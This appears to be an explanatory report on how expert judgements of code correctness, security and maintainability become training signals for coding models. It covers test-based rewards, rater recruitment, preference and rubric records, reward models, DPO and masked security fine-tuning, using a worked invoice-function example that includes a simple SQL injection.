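# Expert human evaluation of code quality, security and maintainability as a training signal for coding models

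## How coding models are trained and what tests leave out

A coding model is a large language model that writes and edits software, often within an existing project, from a developer's requests in ordinary language. Many coding models now run as agents, which means a surrounding program lets the model open files, run commands and revise its work before returning it. The companies and researchers who build these models improve them with training signals, which are any measurements of a model's output that they use to change its weights, the numbers inside the network that determine what it produces.

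The training signal for coding models usually comes from running tests on the code they write. It can also come from expert evaluation, in which an experienced software engineer or security specialist reads the code and judges whether it is safe, well built and easy to change later. The model's developers then turn that judgement into a score or ranking that the training procedure can use. Experts are slower and more expensive than tests, so the reason to use them is to catch what tests miss.

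### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Coding models are trained in stages, which the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes in their usual order. The first is pretraining, in which the network learns mainly to predict the next small piece of text in a very large body of text and code, much of it from public sites such as GitHub. Many code models also learn to fill in a passage removed from the middle of a file. Each wrong prediction leads to a slight adjustment of the network's weights. A pretrained model can continue almost any program plausibly, but it imitates careless code as readily as careful code because public code contains plenty of both.

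In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect demonstrations, each a request paired with a good answer, and train the model to reproduce the answers. People write some demonstrations, and other models generate many more. Each demonstration gives the model one acceptable answer but no information about which of its own habits are bad.

In reinforcement learning the model produces its own attempts. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, give a fully specified example from early 2025. They started from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and gave it real bug reports from GitHub along with the relevant files. At every training step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. A scoring rule gave each attempt a number, the reward, and the procedure then compared each reward with those of the other attempts at the same problem:

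advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To keep the changes small, it caps how far a single step can shift an attempt's probability and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. The model learns from rewards only when they differ between attempts. If all 16 attempts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards don't change the model.

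After 1,600 such steps the model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked GitHub issues. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of the same Llama model on demonstrations built from the same material. That copy solved fewer issues, and its average score on five kinds of task other than bug fixing fell, while the reinforcement-learning model's rose.

### Where the reward comes from

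A test is a short program that calls the code with a known input and checks the result. In the simplest test-based reward, an attempt scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. No human scores the attempts, although a human often wrote the tests. Wei and colleagues note that earlier reinforcement learning for code typically relied on such rewards and stayed within competitive programming, where problems are self-contained and easy to run. Real projects are harder to train on because somebody must first build an environment where each project's tests will run, and running them takes computing time.

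Their own reward compared the model's change with the one the project's developers had accepted, without running any code. It returned a similarity between 0 and 1, or −1 if the answer was malformed. The reward therefore relied indirectly on the developers' judgment, but it can undervalue a good solution that looks quite unlike the accepted one. Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, describes an agent that rebuilt a 300-line routine in an HTML-cleaning library and closed the same security hole as the maintainers' fix, yet the two changes had a similarity of only 0.09 on his measure.

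A reward can also come directly from human judgement. A rater compares two attempts at a task and picks the better one, or grades a single attempt. The run that Wei and colleagues describe produced 512 attempts per step, or about 819,000 in total, which is more than any panel of engineers could read. Builders therefore usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' verdicts, or train the coding model directly on the raters' preferences.

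### Correctness, maintainability and security

Raters need a definition of "better" before they can judge code. Software engineering has a standard definition in ISO/IEC 25010, an international quality model for software products whose 2023 edition lists nine characteristics. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on the quality of model-written code, applies four of them to source code.

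Functional suitability becomes correctness, meaning whether the code does what was requested. In practice, this is judged by whether it passes a set of tests. Maintainability is how easily other developers can understand, change and extend the code later. Kadam uses two of the standard's subdivisions of maintainability: analysability, which is how easily a newcomer can work out what the code does, and modifiability, which is how easily they can change it without breaking something. In source code, both depend on features such as naming, structure, complexity and documentation. Security concerns flaws that an attacker could exploit, and performance efficiency covers running time and memory. Kadam keeps the four characteristics separate rather than combining them into one score. He treats correctness as a condition on the other three, because making code tidier doesn't improve it if the change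 breaks it.

Specialists classify security weaknesses with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue kept by the MITRE Corporation. Each entry describes a type of mistake and gives it a number. CWE-89 is SQL injection, CWE-79 is cross-site scripting, and CWE-787 is writing past the end of a block of memory. Flaws found in particular products are numbered in a separate list, called CVE.

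Compagna gives the example of Home Assistant, a home-automation program that once served its error log through a route that skipped the login check. Anyone on the network could read the log, which might contain sensitive data. That particular flaw is CVE-2018-21019, and its type is CWE-200, exposure of information. A test that requested the log and checked its contents would have passed.

Benchmarks have focused mostly on correctness, which now barely distinguishes the strongest models. According to Kadam, the leading system solved 97.00% of SWE-bench Verified by 1 September 2026, while the Llama model had reached 41.0% a year and a half earlier. OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark in February, citing contamination, meaning that the problems had appeared in models' training data. A high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence about the other three characteristics.

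### Pull requests and code review

Engineers were judging these qualities long before language models wrote code. In most shared projects, a developer who wants to change something opens a pull request, a proposal that shows the changed lines next to the old ones and explains their purpose. Automated tests usually run right away. Then another engineer, often one of the maintainers responsible for the project, reads the change in a step called code review. The reviewer comments on particular lines, asks for changes, and eventually merges the proposal into the project or declines it.

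Reviewers check what the tests don't, such as whether a change duplicates something the project already has, whether the next person will understand it, and what happens if a hostile user types something unexpected. They also know things about the project that the request may not mention. Maintainers do turn down code that passes every test.

Code review leaves a large written record. Wei and colleagues collected public GitHub activity from January 2015 to August 2024, copied 4.6 million repositories and assembled 24 million merged pull requests, which they filtered down to about 11 million. For each one they gathered the linked bug reports, the discussion, the reviewers' comments, the original files and every later revision. Their reward used very little of this. The training examples consisted of the bug report, the surrounding code and the final accepted change, so a reviewer's reasons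 for demanding a revision affected the model only through their effect on that final change. The dataset also included only merged pull requests, so it had no examples of changes that maintainers had rejected.

### One function in four versions

An invented example shows how tests and review differ. A company's billing program needs a function that takes a customer's name and returns that customer's invoices. The invoices are stored in a database, which the program queries in a language called SQL. The project already has a 40-line helper routine that turns raw database rows into finished invoices with the right currency and tax. A model makes four attempts at writing the function.

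Version A builds its SQL query by joining strings:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
```

This works for ordinary names, but it allows an attack called SQL injection. If someone enters `x' OR '1'='1` as the name, the quotation mark after the x closes the name early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. The condition is then true for every row, so the function returns every customer's invoices.

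Version C sends the name separately from the command, so the database handles it purely as data, and passes the result to the helper:

```
rows = db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = ?", (name,))
return to_invoices(rows)
```

Version B has the same safe query but copies the helper's 40 lines instead of calling it. It works correctly today, but if the tax rule changes and a developer updates the helper without knowing about the copy, two screens of the program will show different totals. Version D looks as tidy as C but crashes when a customer has no invoices, a case where the tests expect an empty list.

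| Version | Query | Existing helper | Tests | Experienced reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | joined strings, open to injection | called | all pass | rejects |
| B | safe | copied, 40 lines | all pass | asks for changes |
| C | safe | called | all pass | accepts |
| D | safe | called | one fails | rejects |

With a test-based reward of 1 for a full pass, attempts A, B and C each score 1 and D scores 0. The average is 0.75, so the advantage formula gives about +0.58 for A, B and C and −1.73 for D. Training correctly moves the model away from the crash, but it also reinforces the injectable query as strongly as the safe one. If the reward is the reviewer's acceptance instead, only C scores 1, so its advantage is about +1.73 and the other three get about −0.58 each.

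A yes or no from the reviewer is still a crude signal, because a duplicated routine gets the same "no" as a flaw that exposes the customer database. A ranking or a graded score would separate them.

A test with a customer called O'Brien would have exposed A, because the apostrophe breaks the joined query. Nobody thought to include one. Tests can check security, but someone who knows what to look for has to write them.

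### How often working code is insecure

Results like Version A are common. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the SusVibes benchmark from insecure code that human programmers had written. They began with more than 20,000 changes that had repaired known vulnerabilities in open-source projects. For each one they kept, they took the project as it stood before the repair, removed the vulnerable feature, and had an agent write a request for that feature without mentioning security. The benchmark has 186 such requests covering 79 CWE types, in projects that average 236,000 lines.

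An average of 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests then check the code a coding agent produces. A task qualified only if the old vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, so every task has a known example of code that works but is insecure. People also checked the security tests and rewrote any that only one particular implementation could pass.

In the original experiments, SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code on 57% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure on only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable. Naming the relevant CWE type in the request did not solve the problem, and Zhao and colleagues report that such prompting strategies reduced functional correctness by about 7 points.

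Models have improved a lot since then. In Kadam's October 2026 measurements, Claude Opus 5.5 passed the functional tests on 94.58% of the tasks and the security tests on 56.52%. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 90.18% and 50.11%, and Gemini 4 Argon 91.29% and 47.73%. All three still wrote working but insecure code on roughly four tasks in ten. He found a much smaller shortfall in maintainability. On FrontierCode, a benchmark that adds a code-quality rubric to its functional checks, the leading models scored between 1.25 and 7.59 points lower when the rubric was included. The two benchmarks measure such different things that the difference between the shortfalls may reflect the strictness of the checks as much as the quality of the code.

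The SusVibes figures should be read with some caution. Kadam is the sole author of a preprint that his employer funded, and each model was run only once per task. A pass on security means only that the code avoids the historical flaw behind the task, and it may well contain others. The repairs are also public, so they may have been in a model's training data, and the model could be reproducing them from memory.

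Compagna, writing for the security company Endor Labs, ran SusVibes tasks with a procedure that looks for and removes recalled solutions. He also dropped tasks whose security tests required details that nobody could reasonably guess. Unlike the agents in the original experiments, his were told to follow good security practice. Claude Fable 5.1, the best performer on his leaderboard in September 2026, scored 87.2% for function and 37.4% for security. With recalled solutions included, it scored 93.9% and 41.3%, so the gap between the function and security scores was about 50 points either way.

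## Who the expert raters are and what they record

When an engineer notices that a database query is open to injection, that judgement can't influence a model until someone records it in a form a training program can read. Much of what an expert notices is lost in this process. How much is lost depends on who the rater is, what they can see, and what they have to write down.

### Recruitment, screening and pay

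*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all hire human specialists to judge model output, directly or through outside vendors. According to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, OpenAI had been using programmers from one vendor, Turing, to vet and improve its models' coding for more than a year when Google managers asked for the same service. The managers asked whether it would take 500, 800 or 1,000 people.

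Another vendor, Mercor, hired over 30,000 contractors across many professions in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. An AI system first interviews applicants by video. Those who pass must install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using another AI model to do the judging. A spokeswoman told Mint that some contractors had done this.

Mercor's *Software Engineering Expert*, a standing advertisement, offers $70 to $150 an hour for software work that includes grading model-written code and pointing out code that would pass review but fail in production. Mercor's *Software Engineer (Codebase Deep Reasoning & Evaluation)*, a role that involves reading large production repositories, offered $85 to $125. Advertised rates don't show how many paid hours a rater gets. The Turkish news site bianet described a contractor, hired through a similar broker, whose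 client cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. She was a communications expert rather than a programmer, but such a limit on code review would reward raters who skim.

Academic projects hire far fewer people. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) hired 73 experts through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. *RepoGenesis* (2026), a benchmark in which models build a whole service from a written description, paid two PhDs with at least three years of coding experience about $100 an hour to judge the quality of its tests.

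Some projects screen raters by work history, and others test them. Mokhova and colleagues required a computer science degree and a background in software engineering, then showed each candidate eight pairs of code samples and asked, for example, which had more comments or was more modular. Only candidates who answered every question correctly could continue. The test confirms that a rater can see the difference between two versions, but not that the rater's preference between them is sensible.

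OpenAI used a more demanding test to select raters for the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. According to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company's engineers first carefully labelled 50 tasks and built onboarding tests from them. The 93 Python developers who passed then examined 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark, with three people labelling each one. They judged the tasks rather than any model's code, flagging vague issue descriptions and tests that might reject a valid solution, and rated the severity of each problem from 0 to 3. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks as a result.

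None of these projects recruited people as security specialists. The closest is *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents. Its three annotators had degrees in fields such as information security and software engineering, and more than two years of Python experience. Many working engineers would recognise the injection in Version A. They are more likely to miss a flaw like the one in Home Assistant, where a single route skipped the login check, if they don't routinely think about how an outsider might reach the program.

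These projects didn't depend on maintainers either. OpenAI's developers didn't necessarily know the codebases they worked on, as a maintainer would, so they got time to become familiar with each one.

### What the rater sees

The cheapest arrangement is to show the rater only the request and the code. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, raters saw a conversation of up to 2,000 words and two possible replies. They could use a search engine, but they had to skip any task that depended on files outside the conversation.

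Access to the full repository can reverse a rater's judgement. Suppose a rater compares Versions B and C of the invoice function without seeing the rest of the billing program. C calls a routine named `to_invoices` that isn't shown, while all of B's code is visible. A careful rater could reasonably prefer B. With the repository open, the same rater would see that B has copied 40 lines the project already had.

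Reading the repository takes time. The *SWE-Cycle* annotators worked with the issue description, a reference solution, the agent's change and the logs from running it, and averaged one task an hour. Augment Code's *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (2024) estimates that a rater might need a whole day to understand enough of a million-line codebase to label one example. Augment Code sells a coding assistant and was presenting its own alternative to hand labelling, so its estimate is probably high.

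A rater can also watch the program run. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *BigCodeArena* that people often misjudge whether code works when they only read it. In one of their examples, two models each write a gallery website, and both programs look reasonable as text. When they run, one displays a clean grid of images and the other produces a worse result.

Their public website, launched in February 2025, collects votes on such comparisons. A user types a request and two unnamed models answer it. The site runs both programs in isolation and shows the results only when both have finished, so that a faster model gains no advantage. The user can try each program and edit its code, then votes for one model, a tie or "both bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. Users can also say which model did better on particular qualities, including correctness, efficiency and maintainability.

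In five months the site gathered 14,123 conversations from more than 500 internet addresses. Zhuo and colleagues kept votes only from conversations with at least two exchanges in which the code had run, which left 4,731. Most of the addresses presumably belonged to members of the public, who got free use of the models but no pay. Their experience is largely unknown. The project also recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience, twelve of whom had used Python for at least three years, including three who had used it for more than five. The votes therefore mix expert and public opinion.

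A rater who ran the invoice function for a customer with no invoices would find the flaw in Version D. Running it for an ordinary name wouldn't distinguish A, B and C, which all return the same correct list. The rater still has to read the code or know what input to type to find the injection or the copied helper.

### Six forms of record

The same reviewer could leave any of these records after looking at the invoice function. The scores and weights are invented.

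| Form of record | Example |
|---|---|
| Choice between two versions | C is better than A |
| Score for each attribute, 0 to 2 | A: correctness 2, security 0, maintainability 2 |
| Review verdict with a reason | B: request changes, because it duplicates the helper |
| Written critique | A: "A quotation mark in the name changes the query. Send the name separately." |
| Corrected version | A, with its query replaced by the one from C |
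| Rubric written in advance | Name sent separately from the query, 4 points; empty list when there are no invoices, 3; existing helper called, 2; clear naming, 1 |

Choosing between two versions is usually the quickest judgement for a rater, because it requires no scale and no fixed idea of what counts as good. But the choice records little beyond which version the rater preferred. "C is better than A" and "C is better than B" look the same in the data, even if A exposes the customer database and B only creates extra work later. A preference for B over A also doesn't show that B itself needs changes.

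Some datasets record how strongly raters prefer one sample to another. Mokhova and colleagues used a six-point scale from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B", with no neutral option because people tend to settle on it. Three experts rated each of 2,944 pairs of Python samples that differed in commenting, modularity, complexity or readability. Raters were shown how the two samples differed, so they only had to record a preference, not find the difference themselves. A six-point scale can show that raters prefer one sample to a second more strongly than to a third, but it doesn't show why.

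Scores for separate attributes show which quality failed, and they require the rater to look for security problems if security is on the form. They don't show where the fault is or how much tidiness would make up for a given amount of risk. They can also be slow to produce. In *SWE-Cycle*, annotators scored 489 complete attempts on six dimensions, each from 0 to 2, to check an LLM judge's scores. At their rate of one task an hour and a wage of $100 an hour, grading the 512 attempts in a single step of the reinforcement-learning run described in the previous section would cost $51,200.

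In a review verdict, the rater decides whether the code is good enough for the project to accept as it stands, which a comparison can't establish. A rejection over a copied routine is recorded the same way as one over a database left open, so nearly all the useful detail is in the rater's reason.

A written critique explains the fault and often suggests a repair. The explanation may also apply to other programs, since any query that inserts a user's text directly has the same problem as Version A. However, training software needs numbers or examples, so someone has to convert the prose into a score or train a model on the text itself. Writing a critique also takes longer than choosing the better version. Mokhova and colleagues asked for reasons only where an expert had a slight preference, and collected them from 26 experts for 514 pairs.

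A corrected version of the code is the most exact record of what the expert wanted. It can serve as a demonstration for supervised fine-tuning, and together with the original it makes an unusually clean preference pair, because the two programs differ only in the flaw. But it contains only one acceptable repair and no explanation, so a model might learn the new line without learning what was wrong with the old one.

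The expert also has to do the work rather than comment on it. The Information reports that at least 300 people on one OpenAI project earned $100 an hour answering difficult science questions. Each question took about two hours, so a single written answer cost about $200. Repairing one query would take much less time, and rewriting a change that spans a large project could take more.

An expert writes a rubric once for each task, before seeing any attempts, so a polished attempt can't lead the expert to lower the standard. Other people or models can then apply the rubric to any number of attempts. The weights in the table reflect the expert's priorities and give C a score of 10, B 8, D 7 and A 6. But a rubric covers only what its writer foresaw, so a version that did everything on the list and also copied each customer's name into a public log would still score 10.

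The work advertised in Mercor's *Senior/Staff Code Review Experts* includes writing a problem based on a system the engineer has shipped, with its requirements, constraints and likely failures. The engineer also supplies the reference answer used to grade a model's attempt. Mercor promises applicants that their standards will become the rubric for frontier AI, but this is recruitment copy and doesn't show how much weight any laboratory gives to security or maintainability.

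### From several opinions to one label

*HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, reduces several opinions to one label. It has 40,476 comparisons, including 8,857 about code. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, found the raters for the code portion and required them to have worked in software engineering. About a quarter of them were in the United States, a fifth in India and 15% in Egypt. The code covers 14 programming languages, and 38.2% of it is Python.

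The coding requests came from conversations ChatGPT users had shared publicly by April 2023. Wang and colleagues generated new replies with 17 models that were popular in August 2024. The replies averaged about 2,100 characters, including explanations, so the raters were mostly judging short programs, much smaller than the project-wide changes coding agents now make.

Three to five people independently judged each pair of replies. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, then ranked the pair on a scale from −3 (the first reply is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). They based the ranking first on overall helpfulness and then on correctness, and had to justify it in 10 to 50 words.

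For code, Wang and colleagues also instructed raters to consider whether the program had enough comments to be readable and whether it followed an established coding style. Both affect maintainability. None of the five scores concerned security, so a rater who noticed the injection in Version A had to reflect it in the correctness or helpfulness score.

The written justifications reflect these instructions. In the code portion, 55.1% of justifications contained a word associated with correctness, such as "incorrect" or "missing", and 38.0% contained a word associated with length or detail. Wang and colleagues didn't count words related to security.

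Raters who considered two replies tied were supposed to rate the shorter one slightly better. That rule would usually favour C over B, because B has 40 extra lines. The label would be correct, but it would reflect length rather than the duplicated tax rule.

Wang and colleagues then kept the three scores that agreed most closely and discarded any others as outliers. They dropped the pair if even those three differed by more than two points. Otherwise they averaged the three and rounded to a whole number. They left pairs with a rounded score of zero in the published dataset but didn't use them to train their reward models.

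Keeping only the three closest scores protects the data against careless raters, but it can also discard the score of the one rater who saw a problem. Suppose five engineers compare A with C. Four overlook the injection vulnerability in A and find A slightly easier to read, so each records −1. The fifth sees the vulnerability and records +3. The three closest scores are all −1, so the dataset stores A as slightly better.

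OpenAI had used the opposite rule when it screened SWE-bench tasks. It took the most severe of the three labels, so one developer's serious objection was enough to remove a task. OpenAI acknowledged that this probably threw out some sound tasks. For security weaknesses, a rule like this keeps more of what the experts found, because one reader may catch a weakness that two other competent readers miss.

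### Signals from ordinary work

Developers who are not hired as raters still judge model-written code every day when they keep, rewrite or delete a suggestion. Augment Code trained a reward model on this behaviour, using data from its own developers and consenting users. The company recorded sequences of text changes, along with regular copies of the repository and the state of the editor. It rejected the chatbot method of showing two answers side by side because choosing between them interrupts a programmer's work.

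Augment Code reports that, on its own benchmark, training on these signals improved its code-completion model as much as doubling the model's size would have. The company's post also equates the gain with ten times more fine-tuning data in one place and twice as much training data in another. It doesn't explain how the reward model turned a sequence of edits into a score, so outsiders can't tell which habits the training rewarded.

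Acceptance is weak evidence of a suggestion's quality. A developer may accept Version A because it returns the right invoices, and the log then records approval of an injectable query. Another developer may accept a clumsy suggestion because they plan to rewrite it, or reject Version C because they had a different function in mind.

Reverts are weaker evidence of bad code than they seem. A team may revert a sound change because it conflicted with another one or because a release date moved. Teams can also revert faulty code only if they have found the fault, and an injection vulnerability can go unnoticed for years.

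A merged pull request carries more weight because someone responsible for the project agreed to take the code. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) examined 8,106 bug-fixing pull requests from five coding agents. Maintainers had merged 65.0% and closed 26.1% without merging, and 8.9% were still open. The merge rate was 81.6% for OpenAI Codex and 42.4% for GitHub Copilot. The agents weren't working on the same bugs in the same projects, so those rates can't be used to rank the quality of their code. A merge also doesn't show how closely anyone read the change.

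Alam and colleagues read the discussion and code behind a random sample of 326 of the closed requests to find out why they were closed. In 22.1% of cases, another pull request had already fixed the problem. Another 9.2% had closed automatically after a period of inactivity, and in 8.0% the bug no longer mattered. In 14.1%, the review never started, never finished or left no explanation. So in just over half of the sample, the closure didn't establish that anything was wrong with the code. Failed tests, wrong or incomplete fixes, and build or deployment failures accounted for 38.7%. Maintainers had turned down a revised fix after a full review in only 4.9%.

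A model trained to avoid every pull request that maintainers closed would therefore learn to avoid many changes that nobody had judged to be bad. Sorting the closures by cause would help, but it requires the kind of manual work that behavioural signals were meant to avoid. Alam and colleagues spent about 100 person-hours on their 326 cases, with two people labelling each one, or roughly 18 minutes of work per pull request.

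## How expert judgements change a model's weights

Training software adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. To use an expert's judgement, developers have to write a loss that falls when the model does more of what the expert approved. A corrected program, a preference between two programs and a rubric score each need a different calculation, and the choice affects how much of the expert's reasoning reaches the model.

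### Fine-tuning on corrected code

A corrected program can go straight into supervised fine-tuning. A model writes code one token at a time, a token being a short piece of text such as a word, a bracket or part of a name. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For an expert's program, the loss adds up how surprising the model finds each token:

loss = −[log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(last token)]

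Each probability depends on the request and the tokens already written. The loss uses the natural logarithm, so a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one at 0.1 adds 2.30. If a model usually builds its queries by joining strings, it would give a low probability to the question mark that stands in for the customer's name in Version C of the invoice function, so that token would contribute a large share of the correction.

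Someone also has to decide which corrections belong in the training set. *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) describes SVEN, a security method built on repairs to public projects, and reports that existing collections of such repairs contained many mistakes. One collection was compiled by matching keywords in developers' descriptions of their changes. A change that only altered a directory name was listed as the repair of a path traversal weakness, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, because its description contained "path" and "fix". Other entries mixed a real repair with unrelated restructuring, or depended on a function that existed in only one project.

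Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev inspected code changes by hand and kept 803 pairs of functions, each showing the code before and after a real security fix. The pairs covered nine CWE types. In their tests, training on this set gave better security and functional correctness than training on an uncurated set that added about 19 times as many pairs. They used expert judgement to choose the training examples, and nobody scored any model's output.

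Fine-tuning on corrected code raises the probability of Version C and lowers the combined probability of all other programs, but it doesn't single out Version A. If the model's developers also have the rejected version, they can train the model specifically against it.

### Fitting a reward model to preference pairs

A reward model turns pairs into scores. Developers usually start from a language model and replace its final layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that produces a single number. They then need a rule connecting two such numbers to a rater's choice. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians devised in the 1950s for paired comparisons:

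P(C preferred to A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of C − score of A))

loss = −log P(the version the rater chose)

Suppose the reward model gives C a score of 1.2 and A a score of 0.4. From the difference of 0.8, it predicts a 0.69 probability that the rater prefers C. The loss is 0.37 if the rater chose C and 1.17 if the rater chose A. Training then raises the score of the rater's choice relative to the other score. The size of the gradient on each score is one minus the probability the model gave that choice. This is 0.31 when the rater chose C and 0.69 when the rater chose A, so the reward model learns more from the pairs it gets wrong.

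The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction, so no particular score marks the point where code becomes good enough to merge.

Disagreement between raters also affects the scores. If three of four raters prefer C, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of preferring C is 0.75, which requires C to score 1.10 higher than the alternative. When the other raters outvote a specialist, the scores therefore favour the majority's choice. In the earlier example, four of five engineers overlooked the injection and preferred A. If the developers keep all five votes, the loss is lowest when the reward model scores A, the injectable version, 1.39 higher than the safe one.

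After training, the reward model can score any number of new attempts during reinforcement learning, which only requires running one more network. Its scores may not match the verdicts experts would have given.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs without training a reward model. The coding model's own probabilities do the work of the scores. Training starts with two identical copies of the model and changes only one of them. A program's score is the amount by which the changing copy has become more likely than the frozen copy to write it, on a logarithmic scale and multiplied by a constant β. Putting those scores into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss:

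loss = −log σ( β × [ log(P_new(C) ÷ P_old(C)) − log(P_new(A) ÷ P_old(A)) ] )

Here σ(z) is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), the same curve as before. At the start the copies assign the same probabilities, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of C by 2 and lowers that of A by 3. The bracket is now 5, and multiplying it by a β of 0.1 gives 0.5. The predicted preference is therefore 0.62, and the loss has dropped to 0.47.

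DPO takes less compute than reinforcement learning with a reward model because it needs no reward model and no new attempts from the model, just the frozen copy and a fixed file of pairs. But its loss depends only on the gap between the changes in the two programs' log-probabilities. If the log-probability of C had fallen by 1 and that of A by 6, the gap would still be 5 and the loss still 0.47, although the model would be less likely to write C, the good version, than before training.

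*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which the DPO loss reaches zero even though the preferred answer becomes less likely. A model has three possible answers with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the only preference pair ranks the first above the second. If training changes the probabilities to 0.2, 0 and 0.8, the loss is zero, but the third answer, which no rater saw, has gained all the probability that the other two lost.

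They observed the same tendency when they trained three small coding models, with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on 2,500 pairs and checked the probabilities every 100 updates. Under DPO, both the preferred and rejected programs became less likely, the rejected ones more so. Fine-tuning the models on the preferred programs beforehand didn't prevent this.

This matters for security because the probability that Version A loses may go to another program with a different vulnerability. A common precaution is to add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred program, which raises its probability again. Yin and colleagues vary the mixture during training, giving fine-tuning more weight while the model assigns the preferred program a low probability and shifting the weight to DPO as that probability rises.

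### Masking the loss for short security fixes

Versions A and C of the invoice function differ only in how they pass the customer's name to the database. Kadam notes that secure and insecure programs often differ by as little as this. He, Vero and colleagues (2024) found in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* that the changed code made up about 9% of the tokens in their collection of repairs.

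In a function of 200 tokens, that would be 18. The fine-tuning loss gives each of the other 182 the same weight as these, so training can reduce the loss a good deal by teaching the model the project's naming habits and layout, while barely changing the chance of an unsafe query.

Preference losses have a subtler version of the problem. Up to the first difference between the two programs, every token has the same probability in both, so those terms cancel. After that point, identical tokens follow different code, so their probabilities differ for reasons unrelated to security, and all those differences enter the comparison. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) reports that SimPO, a relative of DPO that averages token log-probabilities over a program's length, was ineffective on such pairs.

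The remedy is a mask, a list with a 1 for every token that matters to security and a 0 for every other token:

masked loss = −[m₁ × log P(token 1) + m₂ × log P(token 2) + …]

Tokens with a mask value of 0 add nothing to the sum. Software can build the mask by comparing the program before and after the repair and marking what changed.

SVEN trains two settings together, one for secure code and one for vulnerable code, with three losses that use a mask of the changed tokens. The first loss raises the probability of the changed tokens. The second, which has the Bradley-Terry form, makes a repaired token more likely under the secure setting than under the vulnerable one. The third applies only to unchanged code and keeps its token probabilities close to the original model's, which protects functional correctness.

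SVEN leaves the coding model's weights unchanged and instead trains a prefix, a short series of numbers that the model receives before the code. The prefix adds about 0.1% to the model's parameter count.

When a repair only adds code, a mask based on a character-by-character comparison marks the new code in the secure version but nothing in the insecure version, which would leave the training without a negative example. He and Vechev show a web page function that returned users' text unfiltered, so that an attacker could plant a script in it. The repair wrapped the text in a call to an escaping routine. To keep a negative example in such cases, they marked individual characters in secure programs and whole lines in insecure ones.

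He and colleagues then applied masking to the model's own weights in a method called SafeCoder. One of their examples is a function that creates an encryption key. The insecure version asks for 1,024 bits and the secure one for 2,048, so the number is all that matters. On the secure version SafeCoder uses the masked loss above. On the insecure version it uses an unlikelihood loss, which penalises the model for giving a bad token a high probability:

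unlikelihood loss = −[m₁ × log(1 − P(token 1)) + m₂ × log(1 − P(token 2)) + …]

If the model gives "1024" a probability of 0.6, the loss for that token is 0.92. At a probability of 0.1, the loss is 0.11. Training mixes ordinary instruction examples with the security pairs and applies the loss for each example's type, so the model still learns from other tasks. When He and colleagues removed the masks, the share of secure programs fell from 92.1% to 79.9% for one model and from 90.9% to 80.3% for another.

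They used automated tools instead of human judgement to collect new training data. They searched 145 million code changes with keywords, which left about 150,000, and ran the static analyser CodeQL on those it could process. A change counted as a repair if CodeQL reported a weakness before it and none after it. This produced 465 usable pairs, which they added to the pairs from SVEN for a total of 1,268. The SVEN pairs, which had been manually inspected, still made up most of the data. The new pairs can contain only weaknesses that CodeQL recognises.

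*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* uses no human labels for the individual pairs. GPT-4o wrote insecure and secure versions for nearly 10,000 Python tasks covering 431 CWE types, then revised the secure versions once using reports from two static analysers. The paper's method, Localized Preference Optimization, masks both programs so that a SimPO-style comparison covers only some of their tokens, and applies ordinary fine-tuning to the remaining tokens of the secure one. Without the fine-tuning, the models drifted towards code that wouldn't parse, which an analyser can wrongly report as secure.

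After the revision, the analysers still found problems in 12.7% of the dataset. A mask makes wrong labels more harmful, because it concentrates training on the tokens the label marks. If a "repair" fixes nothing, the model still learns it as strongly as a real one. An expert's check can therefore improve masked training more than it can improve training on whole programs.

Masking is less obviously useful for maintainability. Version B copies 40 lines where Version C makes one call, so comparing them marks nearly the whole function. A poor division of work between files may not be traceable to any particular token.

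### Learning from written critiques

Unlike a mask, a critique gives the reason for a judgement. A loss can't use that reason directly, but developers can include the critique in the text the model learns to write. In *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, each training answer first names the type of weakness, describes what insecure code for the task would look like and explains how the secure version avoids the problem, then gives the program. The usual fine-tuning loss covers both the explanation and the program, so the trained model states the danger before it writes any code.

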